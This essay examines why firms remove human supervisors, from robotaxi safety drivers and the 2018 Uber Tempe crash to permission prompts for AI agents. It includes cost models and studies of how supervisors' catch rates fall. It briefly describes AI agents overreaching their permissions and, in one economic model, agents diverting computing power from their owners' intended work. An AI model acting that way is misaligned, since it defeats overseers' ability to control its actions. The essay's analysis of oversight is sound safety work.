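# Commercial pressure to remove human supervisors, from robotaxis to AI agents

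## What a human supervisor costs and what one is worth

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, using hardware and software called an automated driving system. Passengers order it through an app. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), counted about 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities, mostly in China and the United States. The fleet had more than doubled in a year.

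Companies usually start a robotaxi service with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who must take over when the system makes a mistake. With a safety driver, a robotaxi costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company pays for the sensors, computers, extra maintenance and a control centre as well as the driver. The IEA estimates that the driver accounts for over half the total cost of a standard taxi service.

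AI agents have brought the same problem to office work. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms or changing a customer's booking. A developer builds the agent, and a deployer, which may be a company or one person, puts it to work. In both trades, a supervisor is a person whose job is to notice and stop the machine's errors. A deployer who has to pay a supervisor to watch every step loses much of the saving from using an agent. Firms therefore have a clear commercial reason to do without supervisors. Whether they do so too early is harder to say, and depends on what the supervisors were worth.

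### Near and distant supervisors

Supervisors differ in how far they are from the machine and how much of the time they watch it. Safety drivers are the closest. When Uber and the British company Wayve put 15 cars on London's streets in September 2026, each had a safety driver who, according to Bangor University, might have seconds to recognise trouble and take control. Tesla uses the term "safety monitor" for an employee who rides in the robotaxi and can stop it but does not necessarily sit at the wheel.

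In China, the robotaxi company Pony.ai moved its operators out of the car in stages. According to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, they sat first in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, then in the back, and finally at a desk elsewhere. One operator, Sun, had assumed that fully driverless service was at least seven or eight years away. By the end of 2022, the company had approval to test without anyone on board, and Sun moved to remote work.

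A supervisor at a desk can still watch one vehicle continuously. This remote monitoring catches problems that would never trigger a request for help from the vehicle. An expert interviewed for *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) remembered a fellow passenger who was so excited by the ride that she forgot her seat belt until a remote employee reminded her.

Supervision on request is cheaper because a person looks only when the machine requests help. Most of what robotaxi companies call remote assistance works this way. When the car encounters something unfamiliar, it sends a query. Within a couple of seconds, according to another of Kaplan's interviewees, an employee sees the camera views with laser-sensor data laid over them and answers, and the car carries on driving itself. If no answer arrives in time, many vehicles try to reach a minimal risk condition,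 a safe state that usually means stopping at the roadside. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person directly steers, brakes or accelerates. Staff at most companies do not do this, though Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

The weakness of supervision on request is that the machine determines when to request help. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, lists this among the challenges of remote help. He says the car has to request help whenever that would reduce risk, even if the extra requests make the company's efficiency figures look worse.

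The most distant form of supervision is review afterwards, where a person reads the log, watches the recording or checks the finished work. Some errors can still be reversed at that point, as when a programmer restores an earlier version of a program, but it is too late to unsend a message or undo a collision.

A company can combine several of these arrangements, so announcements about "unsupervised" cars are hard to interpret. The Next Web pointed out in *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* that removing the employee from the car does not remove the employee in the office, and that a bystander cannot tell whether there is one.

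People usually supervise AI agents through permission prompts, in which the agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so users had to approve almost every step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

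### Labour in a taxi without a driver

The early business case for robotaxis rested on eliminating the cost of the driver. General Motors, then the parent of the self-driving company Cruise, estimated that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, mostly for the driver, and would cost about $1 without one, as Axios reported in *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). But the researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, whose work Axios cited, estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, because robotaxis would spend more time without passengers than carmakers assumed.

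Academic simulations often set the labour cost of a robotaxi at zero. Kaplan and colleagues doubted this, so they took 11 rides in a commercial service and interviewed 13 experts about who did what. Besides driving, taxi drivers clean and refuel the car, help passengers and talk to the police after a crash. Robotaxi companies had given these tasks to service technicians, remote assistants and field agents, and they needed mechanics who could look after sensors as well as engines.

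*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compared the costs of a taxi service and a robotaxi service item by item, drawing on 27 interviews. Labour remained a significant cost for the robotaxi service, but it was still cheaper to operate than the taxi service. Switching from taxis to robotaxis would eliminate between 57% and 76% of frontline jobs, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay better. The result was very sensitive to staffing when each worker covered only a few vehicles, although firms reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

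*A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) described how companies split some of the old tasks across several roles, combined others into one role, and created new roles to support the machine. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has made a similar point in response to fears about jobs. *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that the company expects to keep needing technicians and operators.

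Robotaxis' lower operating costs have not yet made them cheaper to ride in. The IEA found that in 2026 a robotaxi trip still cost more than other ride-hailing in both China and the United States, though the gap had narrowed. Much of the expense is fixed. In *Shared Roadways Platforms & Benefits*, a study partly funded by the ride-hailing company Lyft, Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue that an extra robotaxi mile costs much less than an extra mile with a human driver, so owners will want to keep their cars on the road as close to 24 hours a day as possible. A safety driver removes this advantage because the wage bill grows with every hour the car is out.

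Estimates from China show how much labour costs can affect a robotaxi's profitability. The broker Shenwan Hongyuan estimated the daily costs of successive robotaxis from the technology company Baidu, which AutocarMax (2026) reported in *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”*. A fifth-generation car costs 575 yuan a day, including 230 for labour, and takes in 240. A sixth-generation car costs 294 yuan, including 77 for labour, and takes in 288, so it nearly breaks even. Labour accounts for 153 of the 281 yuan saved, more than the cheaper vehicle does. With the old labour bill, the new car would lose about 160 yuan a day instead of 6.

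These are a broker's estimates, not Baidu's accounts. The new labour figure is almost exactly a third of the old one, and the broker may simply have divided by three, since AutocarMax says Chinese policy requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Even so, the calculation shows what a company gains when a supervisor oversees several cars remotely instead of sitting in one.

### When a firm keeps its supervisor

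So far this is only the cost side. A supervisor also prevents losses, and a firm that thinks clearly will set one against the other. The formula below is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm keeps a supervisor while

e × c × H × s > w + d

On the left, e is the number of serious errors the machine makes per hour, and c is the catch rate, the share of those errors the supervisor notices and stops. H is the harm, in dollars, of an error that nobody catches, and s is the share of that harm the firm pays. On the right, w is the supervisor's hourly wage, and d is the value the firm loses each hour because supervision slows the machine down.

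Suppose a supervisor costs a firm $30 an hour in wages and delays. The machine makes one serious error every 1,000 hours, the supervisor catches half of these errors, and each uncaught error does $200,000 of harm, all of which the firm pays for. The supervisor then saves the firm $100 an hour on average, which is more than the $30 cost, so the firm keeps the supervisor. The examples below change one of these numbers at a time.

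| What changes | Worth to the firm, per hour | Worth to society, per hour | Expected harm per hour with no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Errors fall tenfold | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Catch rate falls to 0.14 | $28 | $28 | $200 |
| Firm pays a fifth of the harm | $20 | $100 | $200 |

In each of the last three rows, the supervisor is worth less than $30 an hour to the firm, so the firm removes the supervisor. The machine has become safe only in the row where errors fall tenfold. In the row with a catch rate of 0.14, the machine is as dangerous as before and the supervisor is nearly useless. Removing the supervisor then does little harm, but it might be more sensible to find a better way of supervising or to stop running the machine, and the formula includes neither option. In the row where the firm pays a fifth of the harm, the supervisor still prevents $100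 of harm an hour, most of it to other people.

By the same arithmetic, a firm that pays for all the harm should remove the supervisor once serious errors are rarer than one in about 3,300 hours. A firm that pays for only a fifth of the harm will do so at one in about 670. Between those two error rates, removing the supervisor saves the firm money at everyone else's expense. The size of this gap in practice depends on liability law, insurance and how much a bad crash damages a company's reputation. A firm that could lose its operating permit over one accident may face a cost larger than the harm itself, which would make it more cautious than society needs.

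The low catch rate is plausible. In an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants using ordinary step-by-step approval refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they were shown in prompts.

A safety driver hardly slows a car, but a programming agent that stops for approval does nothing until its user comes back. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with the old defaults nobody could start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, software makes the permission decisions. Anthropic's business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Those customers chose the mode, so some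 of the difference may come from how they differ from other customers. If the approval prompts accounted for all of it, they would be reducing output by a fifth, which for a well-paid programmer would cost a considerable sum per hour.

Remote supervision also changes the calculation, because one worker can cover several cars. If we ignore delay and assume that a remote worker on $30 an hour covers ten cars, w falls to $3 per car. At the improved error rate of one in 10,000 hours, that worker is worth the wage if they catch just 15% of serious errors, whereas a safety driver on the full wage would cost more than all the harm they could prevent. A firm therefore has good reason to replace on-board supervisors with remote ones before it gives up supervision altogether. But remote staff also free stuck cars, which earns money whether or not anyone catches an error, so a robotaxi company's decision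 to keep them is weak evidence that it does so for safety.

Nor does a firm have to remove supervision all at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a comparable formula for agents, offered as a conceptual model and not as an estimate from data, in which the firm chooses what share a of the agent's actions go ahead without review. If r is the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm of one unreviewed action, the cost per action is

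T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how far errors spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either. With β at zero the best policy is all or nothing: review everything if h exceeds r, and otherwise nothing. When errors do spread, and h is below r, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (r − h) / 2βh. Take β as 1.5 and h as three-tenths of r, and this comes to 0.78, so the firm should review about a fifth of what the agent does. Once h falls below a quarter of r, the cheapest policy is no review at all. The formula flatters reviewers somewhat, since it assumes that they catch every error they look at. It also assumes that the firm bears all the harm.

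### Pressure that grows with the product

As a machine improves, it makes errors less often, but the supervisor's wage stays the same. Each improvement therefore makes the supervisor look more expensive for what the firm gets. This suggests that pressure to remove the supervisor grows as the product improves, whether or not removal is safe yet. We test this claim against the record of robotaxis and AI agents.

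The catch rate also tends to fall as errors become rarer, which probably makes this worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases. Bangor University pairs her observation with a 2025 study of doctors who had got used to AI help in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using the AI. In the worked example, a tenfold fall in errors and a catch rate of 0.14 make a supervisor worth $2.80 an hour. A firm would not pay $30 an hour for that, and a fair-minded regulator would struggle to require it.

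Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that an agent becomes more useful as people inspect it less. They write of users no longer approving each action: "That reduction in stepwise supervision is part of the product." In their account, the checking moves into the software around the agent, which sets permissions, keeps logs and decides when to stop. They looked for such controls in 63 public papers and documents, chosen for their technical detail. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and a way to recover from a mistake in 2. Companies may have controls they don't publish, so these counts measure disclosure. Even so, such low counts for checkpoints and recovery would be odd if software were already in place to replace the human supervisor.

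The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a similar worry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They model an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens until it is rational for each firm to deploy unchecked systems while others carry part of the risk. This is the case of a small s across a whole economy. They add that firms that automate junior work also stop training people who could later have checked it.

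*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models agents that may divert computing power from the work their owners intended. The more they divert, the more likely a loss that hits every firm, but each owner ignores its own contribution to that shared risk. More verification does not always help. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare. The result is theoretical, and verification in the model means spending money to make agents less inclined to stray, not employing people to watch them. But it does mean that we cannot conclude that firms employ too few supervisors just because they ignore the harm to others, since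 they may instead be running too many agents.

The formula holds H fixed, but the harm from a single error can grow as a machine improves, because people give a better machine more to do. A car that has managed quiet suburbs goes on to motorways, and an agent that has been reliable with test files gets access to the customer database. If errors become ten times rarer but each does ten times the harm, the supervisor in the worked example is still worth $100 an hour.

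## Safety drivers and the Uber crash, 2009 to 2018

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. For years afterwards, companies testing such cars on public roads relied on safety drivers to catch the system's mistakes. At Uber, which set up a programme in 2015, the safety driver sat with hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, ready to take over.

A second employee, whom Uber called an event tagger, often rode in the front passenger seat. The tagger followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything the engineers might want to examine, such as unexpected braking, which left the driver free to watch the road. An Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the tagger had never had a safety role. But Ryan Kelley, a former Uber safety driver, said that taggers looked out for people about to step off the pavement, and that their company helped drivers stay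 alert through shifts of eight to ten hours on the same loop. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, told CityLab that he always had a second person in the car, even though he tested only on closed tracks.

### Google's highway trial

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes the trial in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them. Within weeks, one of them turned round while travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

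Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, said in 2017 that the company had filmed people sleeping, staring at their phones and putting on makeup while travelling at up to 56 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017). The article dates these experiments to 2013, so Krafcik may have been describing a later round.

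Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but it cited research showing that drivers could be slow to retake control. In a Virginia Tech study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely. In a US government study, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at motorway speed. Google decided to aim for a car that could complete a whole journey without human help, both for safety and to serve people who cannot drive.

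Google's account omits the number of participants and how often they looked away, so we cannot calculate a catch rate from the trial. But the conditions should have favoured attention, because the volunteers had promised to watch the road, they were on camera, and they were in the car that would crash if they missed something.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge warned that automation leaves people out of practice. Bainbridge also saw a problem in automating a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then asking a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this checking for long, and cited experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in Britain in the 1940s.

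Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. The session lasted two hours, but the share of double steps they caught had fallen by 10 to 15 per cent after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour when very little happens. She proposed an automatic alarm, although somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

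Uber's safety drivers could work for four and a half hours before a compulsory break, though Uber recommended stopping every two and a half hours.

People miss more failures when failures are rare, as well as when they have been watching for a long time. Researchers have found this kind of complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft cockpits. Gerdes told CityLab about an early cruise control system that could detect only moving objects, so drivers had to watch for stationary traffic themselves. It failed so often that they never stopped watching, which made it safer in that respect than its successors. The approval fatigue that Anthropic reported among users of AI agents may be a related problem, though these users at least get a permission prompt when they need to look.

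### One person instead of two

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described Uber's test operation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's centre in Tempe, Arizona, had 40 test cars and employed 254 people to ride in them, more than six for every car. In September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made tagging simpler, Uber merged the jobs of driver and tagger. It told the NTSB that merging the jobs allowed it to run more test cars.

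Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the company could log twice as many miles with the same two drivers. The driver left in each car had to do the tagging as well as watch the road. One Uber engineer compared doing both to looking at a phone 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

Uber's cars still needed frequent human help when the company halved the crew. According to a New York Times report relayed by 12 News, they were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, and Uber said that its figure was not a measure of safety, but the gap is more than 400-fold. Uber seems to have cut the crew because it wanted more miles from its staff. Commercial pressure to remove supervisors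 can evidently come from a company's hurry to catch up as well as from a product's improvement.

A car that needs help every 13 miles can still leave its driver with little to do for long stretches. One former driver in Tempe told CityLab that an hour or two could pass without any need to take the wheel.

Some staff objected to the change. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), citing The Information, says that operations manager Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues days before the fatal crash. He complained of poorly trained drivers and of accidents "nearly every other day", and proposed putting a co-driver back in each car. The NTSB counted only 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting smaller bumps, or cars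 that people were driving manually.

### Emergency braking and the demonstration ride

Two systems in Uber's cars could have braked hard in an emergency. Volvo, which built the cars, had fitted automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise conflicting commands to the brakes.

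Uber had also limited its software to braking at 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on the road where the crash happened. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software waited one second before braking, to allow time to check that the hazard was real and for the safety driver to take over. The car did not alert the driver when this delay began. If, after the delay, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

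Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Journalists reported another motive. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails, reported that managers feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the programme. They hoped to impress him with a ride planned for around April 2018. The New York Times, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), reported that the Arizona team wanted to complete the ride without any human intervention.

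According to Business Insider, a product document in November 2017 set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration, Uber's phrase for events such as hard braking or a sudden jerk. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said this was for safety, because sudden braking or swerving could endanger other road users, and the safety driver should already have taken over if a threat was real. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

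In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and documents in attributing the decision partly to the wish to impress Khosrowshahi. The timing lends this some support, but the engineers gave much the same explanation in their email that Uber later gave the NTSB. Some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider instead blamed poor communication between teams. Whatever the motive, Uber made its cars more dependent on the safety driver within weeks of leaving that driver alone in the car.

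Uber's bonuses and targets may also have discouraged drivers from intervening. In a safety report published after the crash, the company admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explains that when a company rewards miles driven without human help, it puts pressure on its staff not to take the wheel, even when they should.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

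On a Sunday evening in March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in one of the Volvos, on her second lap of an 11-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. The NTSB used the car's data and video to reconstruct the next few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
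|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
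| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; begins the one-second delay | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Holds off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

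Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. The extra tagging work that worried Uber's engineers therefore did not cause this lapse.

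An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. The NTSB calculated that a driver already watching the road could have seen Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. But even if the car had sounded an alarm when it first detected Herzberg, a distracted driver would have had about three and a half seconds to start braking, less than the drivers in the Virginia Tech study needed to regain control safely.

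### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

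Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the footage they did watch led Uber to identify 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule. The company retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

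The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but her case differs from the vigilance experiments. Mackworth's participants were trying to keep watch when their attention faded, whereas Vasquez's show was playing before the car reached a public road. If dozens of uneventful laps had taught her that she could do this safely, shorter shifts alone would not have solved the problem, though a colleague in the next seat might have. The NTSB regarded the second employee as both another pair of eyes and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, and concluded that removing that person had made testing riskier.

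Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also accused Uber of complacency. In a separate statement, he wrote that the company had removed the observer because everything was going so well. This is hard to reconcile with the reported 13 miles per intervention, unless Uber's managers judged the cars by how rarely they crashed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation. This happens when the public, the press or the courts hold the nearest human responsible for a failure over which that person had limited control. Elish expects it to happen most readily just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes.

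One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early coverage blamed them. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading.

The early response to the Tempe crash fits her account well. The local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. An Uber employee told Business Insider, "People were blaming everything on her."

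The prosecutors' decisions also fit her account. Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Smart Cities Dive reported that Arizona prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable.

However, Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view of the road, working brakes and a rule against using her phone, and the NTSB found that she could probably have prevented the crash by paying attention. But she had no control over the braking software, the decision to have her work alone, or the lack of checks on drivers' attention. It was reasonable to blame her for her part, and Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why nobody else was charged.

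Uber still faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. Fortune (2018) reported in May that the company was closing its Phoenix-area programme and had dismissed 300 test drivers. In the formula for when a firm keeps its supervisor, Uber still bore a substantial share of the harm. But if prosecutors will charge a supervisor but not the company, the company has a reason to keep someone in the seat even when that person catches very little.

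### More supervision or none

Uber responded to the crash by adding supervision. It resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car again. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay from its own software.

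4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues for putting supervision first. Every prototype will make dangerous mistakes, so the main fault was a poor safety driver and a poor system for managing safety drivers. This supervision is expensive because Uber was now paying at least twice as many people per car, plus others to review the footage, and a robotaxi business could hardly make money that way.

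Google had drawn the opposite lesson from its commuters. People could not be trusted to watch a car, so it decided to build one that they did not need to watch. Such a car would also save the supervisor's wage. But a company has to test the car before it knows that nobody needs to watch it. Raj Rajkumar, who led self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab that test cars would clearly be more dangerous without people behind the wheel, even though those people would always be prone to distraction. Waymo was already running some cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel by the time of the crash, but it had spent years testing with safety drivers first.

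## From safety drivers to remote assistance at Waymo and Cruise, 2017 to 2023

Waymo took about three years to remove the safety driver from its cars in Arizona. In April 2017 it began offering free rides to selected residents of the Phoenix area, with an employee at the wheel. That November it announced that some cars were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the back. It started charging for rides in December 2018, with safety drivers at the wheel. In the second half of 2019 it gave a small group of riders trips with no employee in the car, and on 8 October 2020 it opened the driverless service to the public.

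Outsiders had little evidence to judge these steps by at the time. A month before the 2017 announcement, Waymo published a safety report describing its simulations, track tests and 3.5 million miles on public roads, but the report gave no crash rate to compare with human drivers'. California required companies to report how often their safety drivers took over, but Waymo was removing its drivers in Arizona, where that rule didn't apply. Waymo released detailed crash data for Phoenix on 30 October 2020, three weeks after the public launch.

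Those data covered 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over, and found another 29. It expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. If the simulations were right, safety drivers prevented one contact every 210,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph and a wage of $30 an hour, that is about $315,000 in wages for each contact prevented.

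This is a respectable case for removing the driver, but 6.1 million miles were too few to show how often the cars would kill someone, since American drivers cover something like 100 million miles for each road death. Only 65,000 of the miles were driverless. Waymo later estimated that human drivers in Phoenix have 1.29 reported injury crashes per million miles, according to an article quoted under *Robotaxi Economics*, a 2023 post by the blogger dshr. At that rate, a human driver would have about a one-in-twelve chance of an injury crash in 65,000 miles, so Waymo's driverless miles alone provided almost no evidence about injuries.

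### How a remote assistance session works

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026. A session begins when the car encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. The system passes the request to an available agent from a shared pool who is trained for that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or whether anyone is still inside. For harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

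The car keeps driving itself while it waits for a remote agent to answer. Waymo says the car resolves the question before an agent answers in the "vast majority" of cases. Otherwise, the answer arrives within seconds on average. The car checks the advice against current conditions and can reject it or delay acting on it. In one example filmed by Waymo, a car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

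Waymo says explicitly that its agents do not watch cars between requests, and that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do alone. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave the senator a similar account. If nobody answers a request from one of its trucks, the truck is supposed to reach safety unaided, for example by pulling off the motorway.

Remote agents can catch only the errors for which the car requests help, which limits the catch rate. Suppose a car requests help before 60% of its serious errors and agents answer 95% of those requests correctly. The catch rate is then 57%, and more hiring or training cannot raise it above 60%. If the software mistakes a closed road for an open one, it will not request help, and no one will learn of the error until a passenger complains or the car hits something. An attentive safety driver could catch that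 error too.

Waymo says its cars have to be safe without help. If so, remote assistance mainly keeps the service running, and the safety case for removing the driver depends on how often the car makes serious errors by itself. Waymo assesses its remote assistance agents on whether their answers are correct and how long they take. Those measures suit the job of answering questions, but they are little use for judging whether the cars request help often enough.

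### Cruise expands in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 and began charging for them in June. That December, Cruise (2022) asked California's Public Utilities Commission for permission to carry passengers at any hour, starting with 100 cars. By autumn 2023 it had about 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco.

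Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. Mathews (2024) reported in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to…* that some thought Cruise had expanded too soon. One described cars freezing in the middle of junctions. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, and had reduced or halted the fleet when small problems appeared. But the priorities seem to have changed in 2023. One person who worked there said the company wanted to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year, and that chief executive Kyle Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

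Cruise's remote assistance agents worked in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. They suggested routes to driverless cars that were stuck and monitored cars with people at the wheel. If one of those drivers let go of the steering wheel or blinked too slowly, the agents alerted their supervisors.

On 3 November 2023, after Cruise had stopped its driverless service, The New York Times published *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly*. In the passages that dshr quotes, the newspaper reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. It also reported, citing two people familiar with the company's operations, that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

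Vogt replied on the discussion site Hacker News that remote assistance was in use for 2 to 4% of driving time. He said the newspaper's mileage figure measured how often cars started a session, and that many sessions ended before a person looked. He believed that the 1.5 workers included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles, that agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that there was about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces Vogt's comments and CNBC's reporting.

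Vogt's explanation of the staffing figure is plausible. Mathews reports that agents worked 40 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 employees. At one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, the 200 cars in San Francisco needed 10 to 13 desks, or 42 to 56 employees. That is at most 0.28 per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5 the newspaper reported. If Cruise's own ratio was accurate, the remaining employees must have been doing other jobs.

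The same figures suggest that agents were fairly busy. If each car started about three sessions an hour, an agent covering 15 to 20 cars would receive 45 to 60 requests an hour, or roughly one a minute. Sessions took up 2 to 4% of each car's driving time, so they would fill between 30% and 80% of the agent's time, though the car may have resolved some of them by itself. Vogt said that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed to cope with sudden bursts of requests, but at the upper end of this range agents would have had little spare time.

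### How much help the cars needed

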